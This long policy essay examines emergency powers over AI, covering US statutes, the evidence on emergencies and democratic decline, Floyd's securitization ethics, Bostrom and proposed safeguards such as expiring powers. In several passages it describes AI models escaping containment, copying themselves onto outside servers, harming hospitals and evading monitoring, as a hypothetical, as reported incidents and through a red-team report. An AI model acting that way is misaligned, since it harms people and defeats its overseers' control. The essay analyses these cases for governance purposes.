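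The main framework for US emergency powers is the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Congress passed it after a Senate committee found that four old emergencies were still in force, the earliest from 1933. The act does not define an emergency, but it requires a president who declares one to publish the declaration and name the statutes to be used. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it.

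Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency by a majority vote in both chambers, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such legislative vetoes are unconstitutional. Since then, Congress has in practice needed two-thirds of each chamber to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. Michael Waldman, president of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, adds that until recently Congress ignored its duty to regularly review emergencies.

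Declaring a national emergency gives the president access to more than 130 statutory powers, according to Brennan Center research cited in Healy's *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*. Most require little more than the president's signature. Congress wrote none of the major ones with AI in mind, but at least two could apply to it.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, if an "unusual and extraordinary threat" comes largely from abroad. In January 2021 Trump used it to order rules that would make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Biden built on that order in 2023 to try to learn when foreigners were training powerful AI models on American computers.

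The act is poorly suited to an American model that escapes its American developer's control, because neither the danger nor the property is foreign. A president who wanted to use it would therefore have a legal reason to connect the danger to another country. This would encourage officials to present a threat to everyone as a threat to the nation, a framing that Sears blamed for the failure of earlier attempts to protect humanity.

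Section 706 of the Communications Act lets a president take control of wire communications or close them down, but only after proclaiming war or a threat of war. Lawyers have long debated whether it covers the internet. An official could use it to disconnect a network on which a dangerous AI system was running, but this would also cut off everyone else who depended on that network.

The Supreme Court has recently narrowed what a president can do during an emergency. In 2023 it held that a law allowing changes to student-loan rules during emergencies did not let Biden cancel about $430 billion of debt. In February 2026 it ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorize tariffs, which Trump had been collecting under it for about a year. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin 2026) concludes that the court's decisions leave the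 government only a narrow path to regulating models that anyone can download.

These decisions make it risky to base sweeping control over AI on a few general words in an old statute. They do not stop a president from declaring an emergency on weak grounds, because the court ruled on what the statutes authorize, not on whether the emergencies were real. The tariff case also shows that a measure can operate for a long time before the court rejects it.

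The legal powers are broad in some respects and inadequate in others. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that American authorities have no quick and lawful way to cut off the electricity to an AI system. An official facing a real disaster would probably stretch whatever law was at hand, as Lutnick did in June, and the result would be less predictable than action under a statute written for the purpose. Such gaps may therefore be less reassuring than they seem to someone who fears government overreach.

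### Stopping a system and taking it over

Emergency measures concentrate power over AI more easily than power over most industries, because only a few companies build frontier models. An order to five or six chief executives could decide what hundreds of millions of people can use. Many of those people live abroad and cannot vote in American elections. In July, foreign governments were growing wary of Washington's apparent control over the models they rely on, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch".

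The danger of this concentration depends on what officials are allowed to do with an AI system. Officials who can only shut a model down can harm its users, and can favor one company by closing its rival. Taking the model over would also give them its abilities, which could include finding weaknesses in an opponent's computers or searching through the messages of millions of citizens. The Lieu and Moran bill allows the government to stop, restrict and inspect a company's model, but not to run it. A president who nationalized a laboratory during a crisis, as Aschenbrenner expected, would gain much more power than the bill grants.

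The premise about concentration is therefore the best supported of the four, although it matters more for seizures than for shutdown orders. A shutdown order lets a few officials block the use of a technology, while a seizure gives them control of it and so a reason to prolong the crisis.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2021) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline while under a state of emergency than at other times.

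This is a relative increase, so its size depends on how often democracies decline anyway. To take an invented base rate, if 4 in 100 democracies declined in an ordinary year, 7 in 100 would decline in a year under an emergency, and most would still not decline. The length of an emergency matters because the difference grows if leaders keep renewing it. At 4% a year, the chance of at least one decline within ten years is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about a third. At 7%, it is about a half.

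The study cannot easily separate the effect of emergency powers from the effect of whatever led to them. A civil war or financial collapse can weaken a democracy even if nobody declares an emergency. Leaders who already intend to escape constitutional limits are also more likely to declare an emergency. Researchers can adjust for economic growth or armed conflict, but a leader's intentions are much harder to measure.

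Venezuela illustrates the problem. President Nicolás Maduro declared an economic emergency in 2016, within weeks of the opposition taking control of the legislature, and renewed it repeatedly. The Fulcrum's *The Quickest Way to Democratic Demise* describes how he used it to rule by decree and sideline the legislature. But his conflict with the legislature had already begun, and he might have found another way to sideline it without the emergency.

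*Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) compared countries by how much their constitutions favor the executive in an emergency. More people died in natural disasters where the executive gained more power, even after adjusting for the severity of the disasters. Human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the result about deaths, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

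That result matters for AI because it casts doubt on the assumption that concentrating power at least improves the response to a crisis. But countries with different constitutions can also differ in other ways that affect how many people die. A state with a history of coups, for example, may have both a powerful president and poor hospitals, and the hospitals could account for some of the deaths.

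How an emergency affects democracy depends heavily on other institutions, as Turkey and France show. After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkey's government declared an emergency that lasted two years. It dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and held a referendum that greatly increased the president's powers. France declared an emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and ended it two years later with its elections and courts intact. Before it ended, however, parliament wrote several of the emergency powers over searches and movement into ordinary law, where they became permanent.

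The United States is hard to fit into such comparisons, because presidents have kept at least one national emergency in force since the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Most of these emergencies support sanctions and hardly affect Americans' daily lives, but their persistence is still a warning. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin write in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026) that many American emergency powers have become "near-blank checks". The former federal judge Michael McConnell argues in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* that executive power has only expanded since the September 11 attacks.

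### What happened after COVID-19

The pandemic is the best evidence against the view that governments never give emergency powers back. In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2021) surveyed more than a hundred countries and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments often constrained national leaders. This contradicts Schmitt, who thought no institution could effectively restrain whoever decides on the exception, and counts against Posner and Vermeule, who expected judges and legislators to give way.

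American state legislatures went further and took power back from their governors. By September 2021, Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 states with new laws that permanently limited public-health authority. Kentucky's legislature limited many of the governor's emergency orders to 30 days unless it agreed to extend them. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that a disaster declaration expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Republicans led the movement in most states, but New York's Democratic legislature also withdrew the special powers it had given a Democratic governor.

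Congress also passed a bipartisan resolution in 2023 to end the national COVID-19 emergency despite President Biden's opposition, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* notes. Biden signed it, but by then the emergency had lasted three years and he had planned to end it a month later.

*Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) examined 144 countries in 2020 and found that many governments had violated democratic standards during the pandemic, for example by restricting the press or imposing measures without a time limit. Governments that committed more violations did not have lower death rates. This suggests that the violations were unnecessary, but not that lockdowns were useless, since a government can impose a lockdown without violating those standards.

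Some federal measures also outlived their original purpose, which tends to happen when the people who hold a power find a second use for it. In March 2020 the Trump administration used a public-health law to expel migrants at the border without hearing their asylum claims. The policy continued until May 2023, long after most other restrictions had ended, because politicians in both parties had come to value it as border control.

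How far the COVID-19 experience applies to AI depends on who would feel the restrictions. Lockdowns closed schools, churches and businesses, so millions of people had a daily reason to demand their end. Almost no one would notice a secret order to an AI company, and legislators find it much harder to take back a power that their voters do not know about. The closer parallel may be the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which began after September 2001. Most citizens learned of it from a leak in 2013, and Congress ended it in 2015.

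An AI emergency could be harder to end than the COVID-19 emergency. Vaccines and immunity made COVID-19 less deadly, which gave legislators an obvious moment to curb emergency powers. AI systems would probably keep improving after a disaster, so an official could truthfully say that the threat was greater than when the emergency began. A government that had taken over a frontier model would also hold something valuable that it might want to keep, whereas few governors wanted to keep restaurants closed.

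Defenders of emergency powers point to the conditions under which governments use them. A reply to critics on Notice & Comment, a Yale Journal on Regulation law blog, defends a test that courts could apply to emergency measures in stable democracies with active judges and time limits. The COVID-19 record suggests that such conditions help. On the evidence as a whole, an emergency power is likely to persist when it is secret or useful for other purposes, and unlikely to persist when its burdens are visible and many elected bodies can repeal it. Emergency control over AI could easily persist.

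### Emergency powers without an emergency

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Kevin Frazier (2026) warned in October that growing concern about catastrophic and existential risks from AI could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers even before an emergency has occurred.

Trump's border wall emergency supports his argument, since Trump declared it without a sudden crisis. The June directive against Anthropic does too, although Lutnick used export controls rather than an emergency power. States may follow the federal government. In November, California's governor announced recommendations for AI safety standards. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* groups them with congressional proposals that would allow emergency shutdowns. It criticizes the proposals because they assume that somebody can recognize an imminent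 catastrophe but don't define the evidence required. None of them had become law.

However, Sanders was the only prominent politician to have called AI a national emergency by early December, and his statement had no legal effect. Trump had the power to declare one but showed no wish to. Lieu and Moran would let the government act only after an incident had happened, which partly answers Frazier's concern.

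People who think the first serious loss of control could also be the last will object that a law that takes effect only after an incident may come too late, and that Frazier's caution could itself be dangerous. But a power based on forecasts has no natural end. People can see when floodwater has gone down, whereas a prediction that AI may become uncontrollable can remain plausible for decades. Because ordinary people cannot check for themselves whether such an emergency is over, officials who act on predictions need to meet a higher standard of public proof than officials who respond to an event.

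### China's emergency planning

China's government has instead included AI in a permanent system for managing emergencies. Its Emergency Response Law, adopted in 2007 and revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public-health incidents and threats to public order. Officials grade most incidents on a four-level scale, and the grade helps determine which level of government takes command. In February 2025 the Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a revised national emergency plan that lists AI among the dangers officials should prepare for, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks.

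The approach has two advantages. Officials decide beforehand who should watch for trouble, who must report it and who gives the orders, so they do not have to invent a procedure while a system is causing harm. An AI incident can also start as a minor matter for local officials and pass to higher authorities without anyone having to persuade the public that the nation's survival is at stake.

But this system leaves citizens few opportunities to object. China never formally declared a state of emergency under its constitution during the pandemic, yet officials confined Wuhan's residents for 76 days in 2020 and most of Shanghai's for about two months in 2022. No independent legislature or court could end these measures. The government abandoned its strict controls in December 2022, after the virus had spread too widely to contain and people had protested in several cities.

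Voters do not control AI in China, so the worry that a crisis would take it out of democratic control hardly applies there. Emergency planning could still shift power within the state by giving security officials authority over companies that economic ministries had encouraged to grow. An American company that received a shutdown order under the Lieu and Moran bill could sue the government and publicize the dispute. A Chinese company with such an order would in practice have to persuade the officials who issued it, or their superiors in the party.

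## When emergency treatment is justified and how it ends

Governments often keep emergency powers for too long, but that does not show they should never use them. Wæver conceded that securitization may sometimes be necessary but did not say when. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, tried to answer that question by adapting the ethics of just war to securitization.

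### Floyd's criteria for starting

In *Symposium introduction*, which summarizes her book and opens a debate with four critics, Floyd applies her theory only to measures that most reasonable people would reject in ordinary times because of the harm or violence involved. The theory sets five criteria for the decision to start such measures, three for how officials carry them out, and three for how they stop.

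Suppose an American company's newest model escapes from a test, copies itself onto rented servers and disables the computers of several hospitals while looking for more computing power. Twelve patients die. Engineers delete the copies they can find but cannot say whether others exist. The president orders the company to stop running the model for 60 days, without a hearing or clear statutory authority. The order is milder than the detention or violence that most concerns Floyd, so it should be among the easier cases to justify.

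Her first criterion is a just reason, which requires an objective existential threat. Such a threat is a sufficiently probable danger to the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individual people. It need not be as severe as human extinction. If surviving copies of the model would probably disable more hospitals, they meet this criterion because they threaten patients' lives.

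The second criterion is that the referent object, the thing being protected, must be just. Human beings always qualify, so the patients do. A political order qualifies only if it meets the basic needs of its own people and respects those of outsiders. A president who wanted to protect America's lead over China would have to show that people's basic needs depended on that lead.

Right intention, the third criterion, requires the president to be sincere about protecting whatever the order claims to protect. That sincerity would be in doubt if the order spared an equally dangerous model made by a friendly company, or if officials offered to lift it in return for better terms on a military contract.

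The fourth criterion, proportionality, requires the expected good to exceed the expected harm. Officials may count only the good named in the just reason, so they may count the patients' safety but not the chance for rival companies to catch up. They must also count the harm to everyone who relies on the model, including security teams that use it to find flaws in their own software.

Finally, the halt must have a better chance of removing the danger than less harmful options, such as a voluntary pause or a ban on running the model without human supervision. This condition is hard to meet if the surviving copies are on servers that the company does not control, because an order to the company can prevent new escapes but will not stop those copies.

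Floyd leaves out two traditional requirements of just war. She omits legitimate authority because groups other than governments can also securitize an issue, so her theory does little to settle whether the president, Congress or a regulator should order the halt. She also does not require last resort for securitization to be permissible. In a later chapter, *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* (2024), she argues that officials may securitize once the evidence suggests that it is the best option, but are obliged to do so only after they have tried less harmful options and seen them fail. Trying the alternatives gives them better evidence and may reduce the danger enough to make emergency treatment unnecessary.

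She makes an exception where officials already know that the alternatives cannot work. A government under missile attack, for example, does not have to try diplomacy before it shoots the missiles down. People who believe that the first serious loss of control over AI could leave no chance to recover would say the exception covers their case. But they would need evidence as clear as an incoming missile, and tests of a model's behavior seldom provide it.

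### Carrying out the halt and lifting it

While the halt lasts, the measures must be effective, address only the threat that justified them, do as little harm as possible, and respect the relevant human rights. The president could stop the new model but not the company's older ones. Investigators could keep a sealed copy of the new model to study, but officials could not use the crisis to read customers' conversations with it.

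Floyd's criteria for ending emergency treatment are stricter because they impose duties rather than grant permissions. Officials must lift a justified measure once they have neutralized the threat, and an unjustified one immediately. Ideally, they should also announce the end publicly and stop using security language. They should try to prevent a relapse, which here might mean compensating the hospitals and publishing what went wrong.

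Whether the order can end depends largely on how the president words it. If it targets this model's ability to copy itself out of a test, it can end once the company has fixed the fault and outside testers have failed to reproduce it. An order against "the threat from advanced AI" has no such end point while models keep improving.

### When nobody knows the size of the threat

Proportionality depends on a probability that officials may be unable to estimate. Suppose they judge the 60-day halt to be as harmful as ten deaths, and think another attack would kill 1,000 people unless the halt prevented it. The halt is then proportionate if the chance of an attack is above 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. An expert who puts the chance at 5% will support the order, and one who puts it at 0.1% will oppose it. The president has almost no similar incidents to learn from, and so no reliable way to choose between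 them.

The possibility of extinction distorts the calculation further. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which would outweigh the harm of this halt 800 times over and could justify far harsher measures. Floyd's first criterion blocks this reasoning by requiring a sufficiently high probability, but it does not specify how high. Rataj (2022), in *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, objects that the theory relies on identifying real threats to distinguish just from unjust cases, but does not account for how complex it is to evaluate those threats. This objection is serious for AI because informed people's estimates of the danger differ by several orders of magnitude.

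Another objection in the symposium, from the criminologist Ian Loader, is that weighing evidence and comparing possible futures takes time, and people who make a security claim usually insist that there is none. Floyd replies that there is often more time than they say. In Britain, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson's first advice to stay at home with symptoms of COVID-19 and a legally binding lockdown. Floyd also hopes that journalists and citizens will learn to use the criteria to hold leaders to account, as they already do with the ethics of war.

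Officials may have no time for ethics in the first hours of an AI incident, but they will in the following weeks. They could therefore issue a very short-term order on thin evidence and apply the full criteria before extending it. That would limit the harm from a mistake without requiring them to know the size of the danger on the first day.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to think that even well-timed emergency measures could come too late. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

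His main thought experiment is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people. If the police stopped 99.9% of them, eight would still succeed.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments have limited power to prevent crimes, no world body can reliably solve the gravest disputes between states, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop of more than 50% in world economic output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as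 an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's remedies for the most general form of the danger are very effective preventive policing and global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, with AI checking the recordings for suspicious acts. Such a system would take years to build, but a catastrophe might come with only days of warning. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to use it. But building it carefully in calm times might keep people from building something worse in a panic.

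Bostrom offers no overall verdict, and he lists several dangers himself. Surveillance could protect a dictator from revolt, and a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would show people a better alternative. The economist Hanson (2018) replied to an early version of the argument in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. He doubts that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

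The argument also gives weaker support for surveillance of AI development than it first appears to. Bostrom wants the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, such as destroying a city, whereas training a frontier model is legal and not widely condemned in that way. A few large companies do it in data centers that are hard to hide, so a government can inspect them without watching everybody else. Bostrom himself suggests targeted steps in biology, such as background checks and letting a few monitored providers make DNA to order. His case for wider surveillance would be much stronger if small, cheap models could help anyone build a biological weapon. Until then, his point about acting in calm times better supports an ordinary law on frontier models than a surveillance system.

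### The case for declaring an emergency

In 2023, The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* called for an immediate declaration of national emergency. It cited an estimate of a 5% chance that AI would exterminate humanity and said that airlines would ground whole fleets at such odds. It also argued that the profit motive prevents companies from pausing on their own, so the decision belongs to a government that has sworn to defend the country.

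The proposed measures were modest. The president would appoint nonvoting directors, paid by the government, to the boards of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. They would read every internal document about AI development and report on the dangers to the president, who would pass the reports to Congress. The order would expire after a year unless renewed.

The weakness is that the executive would decide whether to extend its own power, since the directors would identify the reasons to continue and the defense secretary would review them. The New Republic also suggested that in a true emergency the president could ignore a Supreme Court ruling against the order, as Abraham Lincoln had defied Chief Justice Taney in 1861. If so, the president could also ignore the order's expiry date. Congress could have required the same inspections by statute, and as of 2023 no attempt to do so had failed.

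Chachko and Linos (2024) argue in *Emergency Powers for Good* that courts should sometimes allow governments to use emergencies to carry out lasting reforms, as governments already do. The usual legal view is that emergency measures may only restore the situation before the crisis. Chachko and Linos set four conditions for allowing lasting reforms: a severe crisis, a transparent procedure with a time limit, broad political consensus, and protection for vulnerable groups against even indirect discrimination.

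The European Union's recovery fund after COVID-19 passes their test. It almost doubled the EU budget, and governments across the political spectrum supported it. George W. Bush's rescue of the car industry in 2008 passes because the leaders of both parties backed it. Trump's border wall and Biden's cancellation of student debt fail because they lacked consensus.

This theory would not help justify the 60-day halt, because the halt aims to restore safety. Chachko and Linos still apply the traditional tests of necessity and proportionality to such measures, including lockdowns. Their argument would apply if the president used the hospital deaths to create a licensing system for all frontier models. That system might be justified under their argument if it had support from both parties' leaders, a time limit, and protection for smaller developers and users.

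Schmidt and Kimbrell object in *Unlawful Actions for Good* that this invites presidents to break the law for causes they consider good. Their employer, AFP Foundation (2024), part of a network of free-market advocacy groups, called the theory an attempt to get around democratic procedure. Chachko and Linos reply in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* that their two new conditions, consensus and stronger protection against discrimination, must both hold. Even a unanimous measure would fail the test if it harmed a vulnerable group, which guards against agreement produced by fear.

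Another problem is that the theory allows officials to bypass the legislature mainly when they have least need to. If leaders of both parties want a licensing system, Congress can usually pass one, and it can act fast after a disaster, as it did with the Patriot Act. But in December 2008 a bill to rescue the car industry failed in the Senate even though the leaders of both parties wanted to help the companies, and President Bush then used money that Congress had approved for banks. Whether his decision was a sensible way around a blockage or defiance of a vote, it is a weak precedent for a permanent system of control over AI.

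### Four ways out of emergency treatment

Lifting an emergency order does not by itself return an issue to normal politics, because officials and voters may still see it as a matter of survival. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (Hansen, 2012) identifies four forms that desecuritization has taken in practice.

The first, change through stabilization, is modeled on Cold War détente. Each side accepts the other as legitimate and stops speaking of their conflict as an emergency, although the conflict continues in the background. The United States and China could do this by agreeing to report dangerous AI incidents to each other while still competing. The drawback is that détente also stabilizes the governments involved, including oppressive ones.

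In replacement, one security issue gives way to another. Turkey's leaders stopped treating Syria and Iran as threats while they began to treat northern Iraq as one. Some theorists think this always happens, because political communities define themselves against enemies. In AI policy, a government could replace fear of uncontrollable AI with fear of Chinese AI. The new threat does not have to be foreign. Wæver suggested that Europe had come to treat its own violent past as the threat, which gave its governments a reason to cooperate. If the AI industry treated a repeat of its own worst accident as the main danger, companies would have a similar reason to share safety research.

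Rearticulation stops an issue from being treated as a security matter by offering a political solution to the original grievance. The Danish and German sides had fought two wars over their border, but a referendum in 1920 and later policies for minorities made it an ordinary one. After the imagined hospital disaster, rearticulation would mean a law on testing and liability that both patients and developers regarded as fair. Hansen warns that no such settlement is final, because politicians can revive an old conflict.

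In silencing, the issue disappears from view. After the civil war in Sierra Leone, aid agencies treated male fighters as a danger to the peace and paid for programs to return them to civilian life. They described women who had fought as victims or camp followers, so the women received far less help. Trump attempted silencing when he dismissed AI fears as a "hoax".

Hansen also points out that a leader cannot desecuritize an issue by declaring that it is no longer a threat, since the declaration itself uses the language of security. This is compatible with Floyd's wish for a public ending, which concerns the emergency powers rather than the threat. The public needs to know that the 60-day order has lapsed and that officials have given up the power. After that, desecuritization depends on whether AI goes back to regulators, courts and budget committees.

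### "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that attempts a rearticulation before any emergency. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and by "normal" they mean that people can govern it as they have governed other powerful technologies, without treating it as a new species. They reject the claim of exceptional danger on which a securitizing move depends, though they do not use securitization theory.

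Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has four main premises. The first is that AI changes society slowly, over decades, because organizations have to redesign their work around it. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors. The second is that a system's power depends on its access to money, machines and institutions as well as on its abilities. The third is that people can keep control of AI with familiar methods such as monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. The fourth is that policies built around superintelligence, particularly restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers, would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from many kinds of failure.

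Developments up to late 2026 support the first premise for much of the economy but not for software. More than a billion people use AI, yet institutions adapt unevenly. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) found that students seldom used an AI tutor offered by 18 Tennessee middle schools. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Adoption there has taken a few years, not decades, and people who fear a sudden leap expect it to begin in those laboratories.

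Capabilities have also grown faster than a reader of the essay would have expected. AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a proof gives a machine no power over anyone, but that answer does not apply to hacking. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July gained access to its systems without anyone there deciding to adopt them.

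That breach also counts against the third premise, since the models escaped from an environment built to contain them. In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, by the evaluation group METR, described several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. OpenAI has since extended it. Someone who regards AI as normal technology will recognize this pattern from aviation, where engineers learn from each failure and correct it. Learning from failures protects people only while the failures are small enough to survive, and the events of 2026 cannot show that they always will be.

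The fourth premise has held up best. The June directive against Anthropic and the restricted release of GPT-5.6 soon afterward both let a few officials and companies decide who could use the newest models. Resilience is also useful whoever is right about superintelligence, because better-defended hospitals would suffer less from a rogue model, a criminal gang or a software fault. The essay therefore gives good reasons to prefer ordinary policy, but its forecasts no longer justify confidence that ordinary policy will be enough.

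Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells reach the same preference without those forecasts. They take catastrophic risk from AI seriously but conclude that governments should build it into conventional policymaking rather than routinely securitize it, because rules based on managing risk last longer and make cooperation easier.

### Ordinary law passed in advance

Governments are less likely to resort to emergency measures if ordinary law already lets regulators act quickly. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, American regulators grounded the plane in March 2019 under existing aviation law, so the president did not have to declare a national emergency. The planes returned to service 20 months later, after Boeing had changed the software and regulators had published the conditions for flying again. A similar law for AI could make the 60-day halt part of normal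 politics. It could let a regulator suspend a model for a fixed period, hear the company within days and lift the suspension once the model passed a published test.

The case also shows that this safeguard is limited by how well people apply the law. The American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing and grounded the plane later than most of its foreign counterparts. An AI law also has to describe dangers that its drafters have not yet seen, and if the description is too narrow, officials will fall back on emergency powers.

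Permanent law also carries a risk. In the symposium, the legal scholar Fiona de Londras points to a resolution that the UN Security Council adopted 17 days after the September 11 attacks. The resolution obliged every member state to change its criminal law to fight the financing of terrorism. The rules that followed were never meant to be temporary, so they look like ordinary law and have no natural end. Floyd concedes that her theory cannot be used to judge them because it covers only exceptional measures. Legislators who write permanent AI rules in the months after a disaster should therefore set a date to review them.

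### Powers that lapse and rising supermajorities

For dangers that no ordinary law covers, the simplest safeguard is to make emergency powers expire. The Cato Institute proposes that Congress should have to approve each yearly renewal of a national emergency, and that new economic emergencies should lapse after 90 days unless Congress approves them. The president would then need a majority in both chambers to continue an emergency, whereas now 34 of the 100 senators can keep one going by upholding the president's veto of a resolution to end it.

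Requiring a majority vote to renew emergency powers may do little to end them. Ackerman (2004) notes that Israel's emergencies expire after a year unless parliament renews them by simple majority, and that the country had been under one since its founding. Ancient Rome had a stricter rule, under which the consuls could appoint a dictator in a crisis, but not one of themselves, for at most six months and with no renewal. About ninety men held the office over three centuries, and none stayed longer than allowed. Sulla and Julius Caesar later revived the title without the time limit.

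Ackerman's own solution lies between the two. A president could act alone for a week or two while Congress assembled. A simple majority could then keep the emergency going for about two months, after which each two-month renewal would need more votes: 60%, then 70%, then 80% for that renewal and every later one. In a chamber of 100 seats with everyone voting, the first eight months would look like this:

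| Months | Votes needed to continue | Opponents needed to end it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 51 | 50 |
| 3–4 | 60 | 41 |
| 5–6 | 70 | 31 |
| 7–8 | 80 | 21 |

If the president's party held 55 seats, it could start the emergency alone. To extend it, the party would need five opposition members to agree that the danger was still urgent at the start of the third month, 15 at the start of the fifth, and 25, more than half of the opposition's 45, at the start of the seventh. The 60-day halt would fit into the first period, but extending it would require some opposition votes.

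The scheme also pushes legislators back toward ordinary law. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so from the fifth month it would be easier to pass a statute regulating the model than to renew the emergency. If 21 members ended the emergency while copies of the model were still attacking hospitals, Congress could respond by statute.

Ackerman designed the scheme for terrorism, which in his view does not threaten the survival of a stable Western democracy. Emergency powers serve to prevent a second attack and reassure the public, and the main constitutional danger is that they last too long. This reasoning suits the hospital incident but suits a threat of extinction much less well, because letting a small minority end the emergency too early could then be worse than letting it last too long.

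Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, object that Ackerman does not make clear which powers an emergency would confer. This gap would be serious for AI, since 51 votes could authorize anything from suspending one model to taking over a laboratory. A workable version of his proposal would list the permitted measures and bar the government from running a seized model for its own purposes.

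### Publication and review

An emergency order on AI should be public from the start, along with the kind of danger it addresses and the test for lifting it. Legislators cannot vote sensibly on renewing the order if they do not know what officials have done, and companies cannot challenge reasons they have not seen. Officials may have good reason to withhold the details of an attack that others could copy, but they can show those details to a judge and a few legislators from both parties.

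Judicial review also has to be fast. A case as slow as the one over Trump's emergency tariffs would end about ten months after a 60-day halt had expired. A court required to rule within two weeks would decide while the halt was still in force. Judges would be better at spotting a false motive or a missing legal power than at estimating the chance that hidden copies exist, which is one reason to combine review with an expiry date.

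### Whether planning makes emergencies more likely

All these safeguards except ordinary regulation assume that there will be emergencies, and planning for emergencies may make them more likely. Ackerman raises this objection to his own proposal: "If you build it, they will come". The objection is that once a procedure exists, officials will be tempted to use it for moderate crises, and talk of emergency will become part of everyday government. Bostrom similarly accepts that his surveillance system could make oppression more likely even when it was not in use.

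The alternative is to leave the matter vague and trust judges to restrain officials afterward. Ackerman describes how this worked after the Supreme Court in 1944 approved the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Lawyers came to condemn the decision, President Ford symbolically rescinded the original order in 1976, and Congress compensated the survivors in 1988. He thinks such a slow recovery is tolerable only if crises come once or twice in a lifetime. Tribe and Gudridge have more faith in ordinary constitutional law, which judges have developed through many past dangers. They doubt that a country can set it aside for a few months and then forget what it did.

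Even without advance planning, the government could respond to an AI emergency, since presidents already have many emergency powers and officials can improvise with other laws, as Lutnick did in June. Planning could make the next response narrower, provided that the trigger is hard to meet. One trigger in the Lieu and Moran bill, concealment from a monitor, is too easy. Advanced models may well meet it many times a year, and officials who could invoke an emergency power that often would soon stop regarding it as exceptional. A trigger that required deaths or major damage would seldom be met, but it would also prevent officials from acting on a clear warning. Legislators could deal with warnings by giving a regulator the ordinary power to suspend a model briefly, and reserve emergency powers for harm that has already begun.
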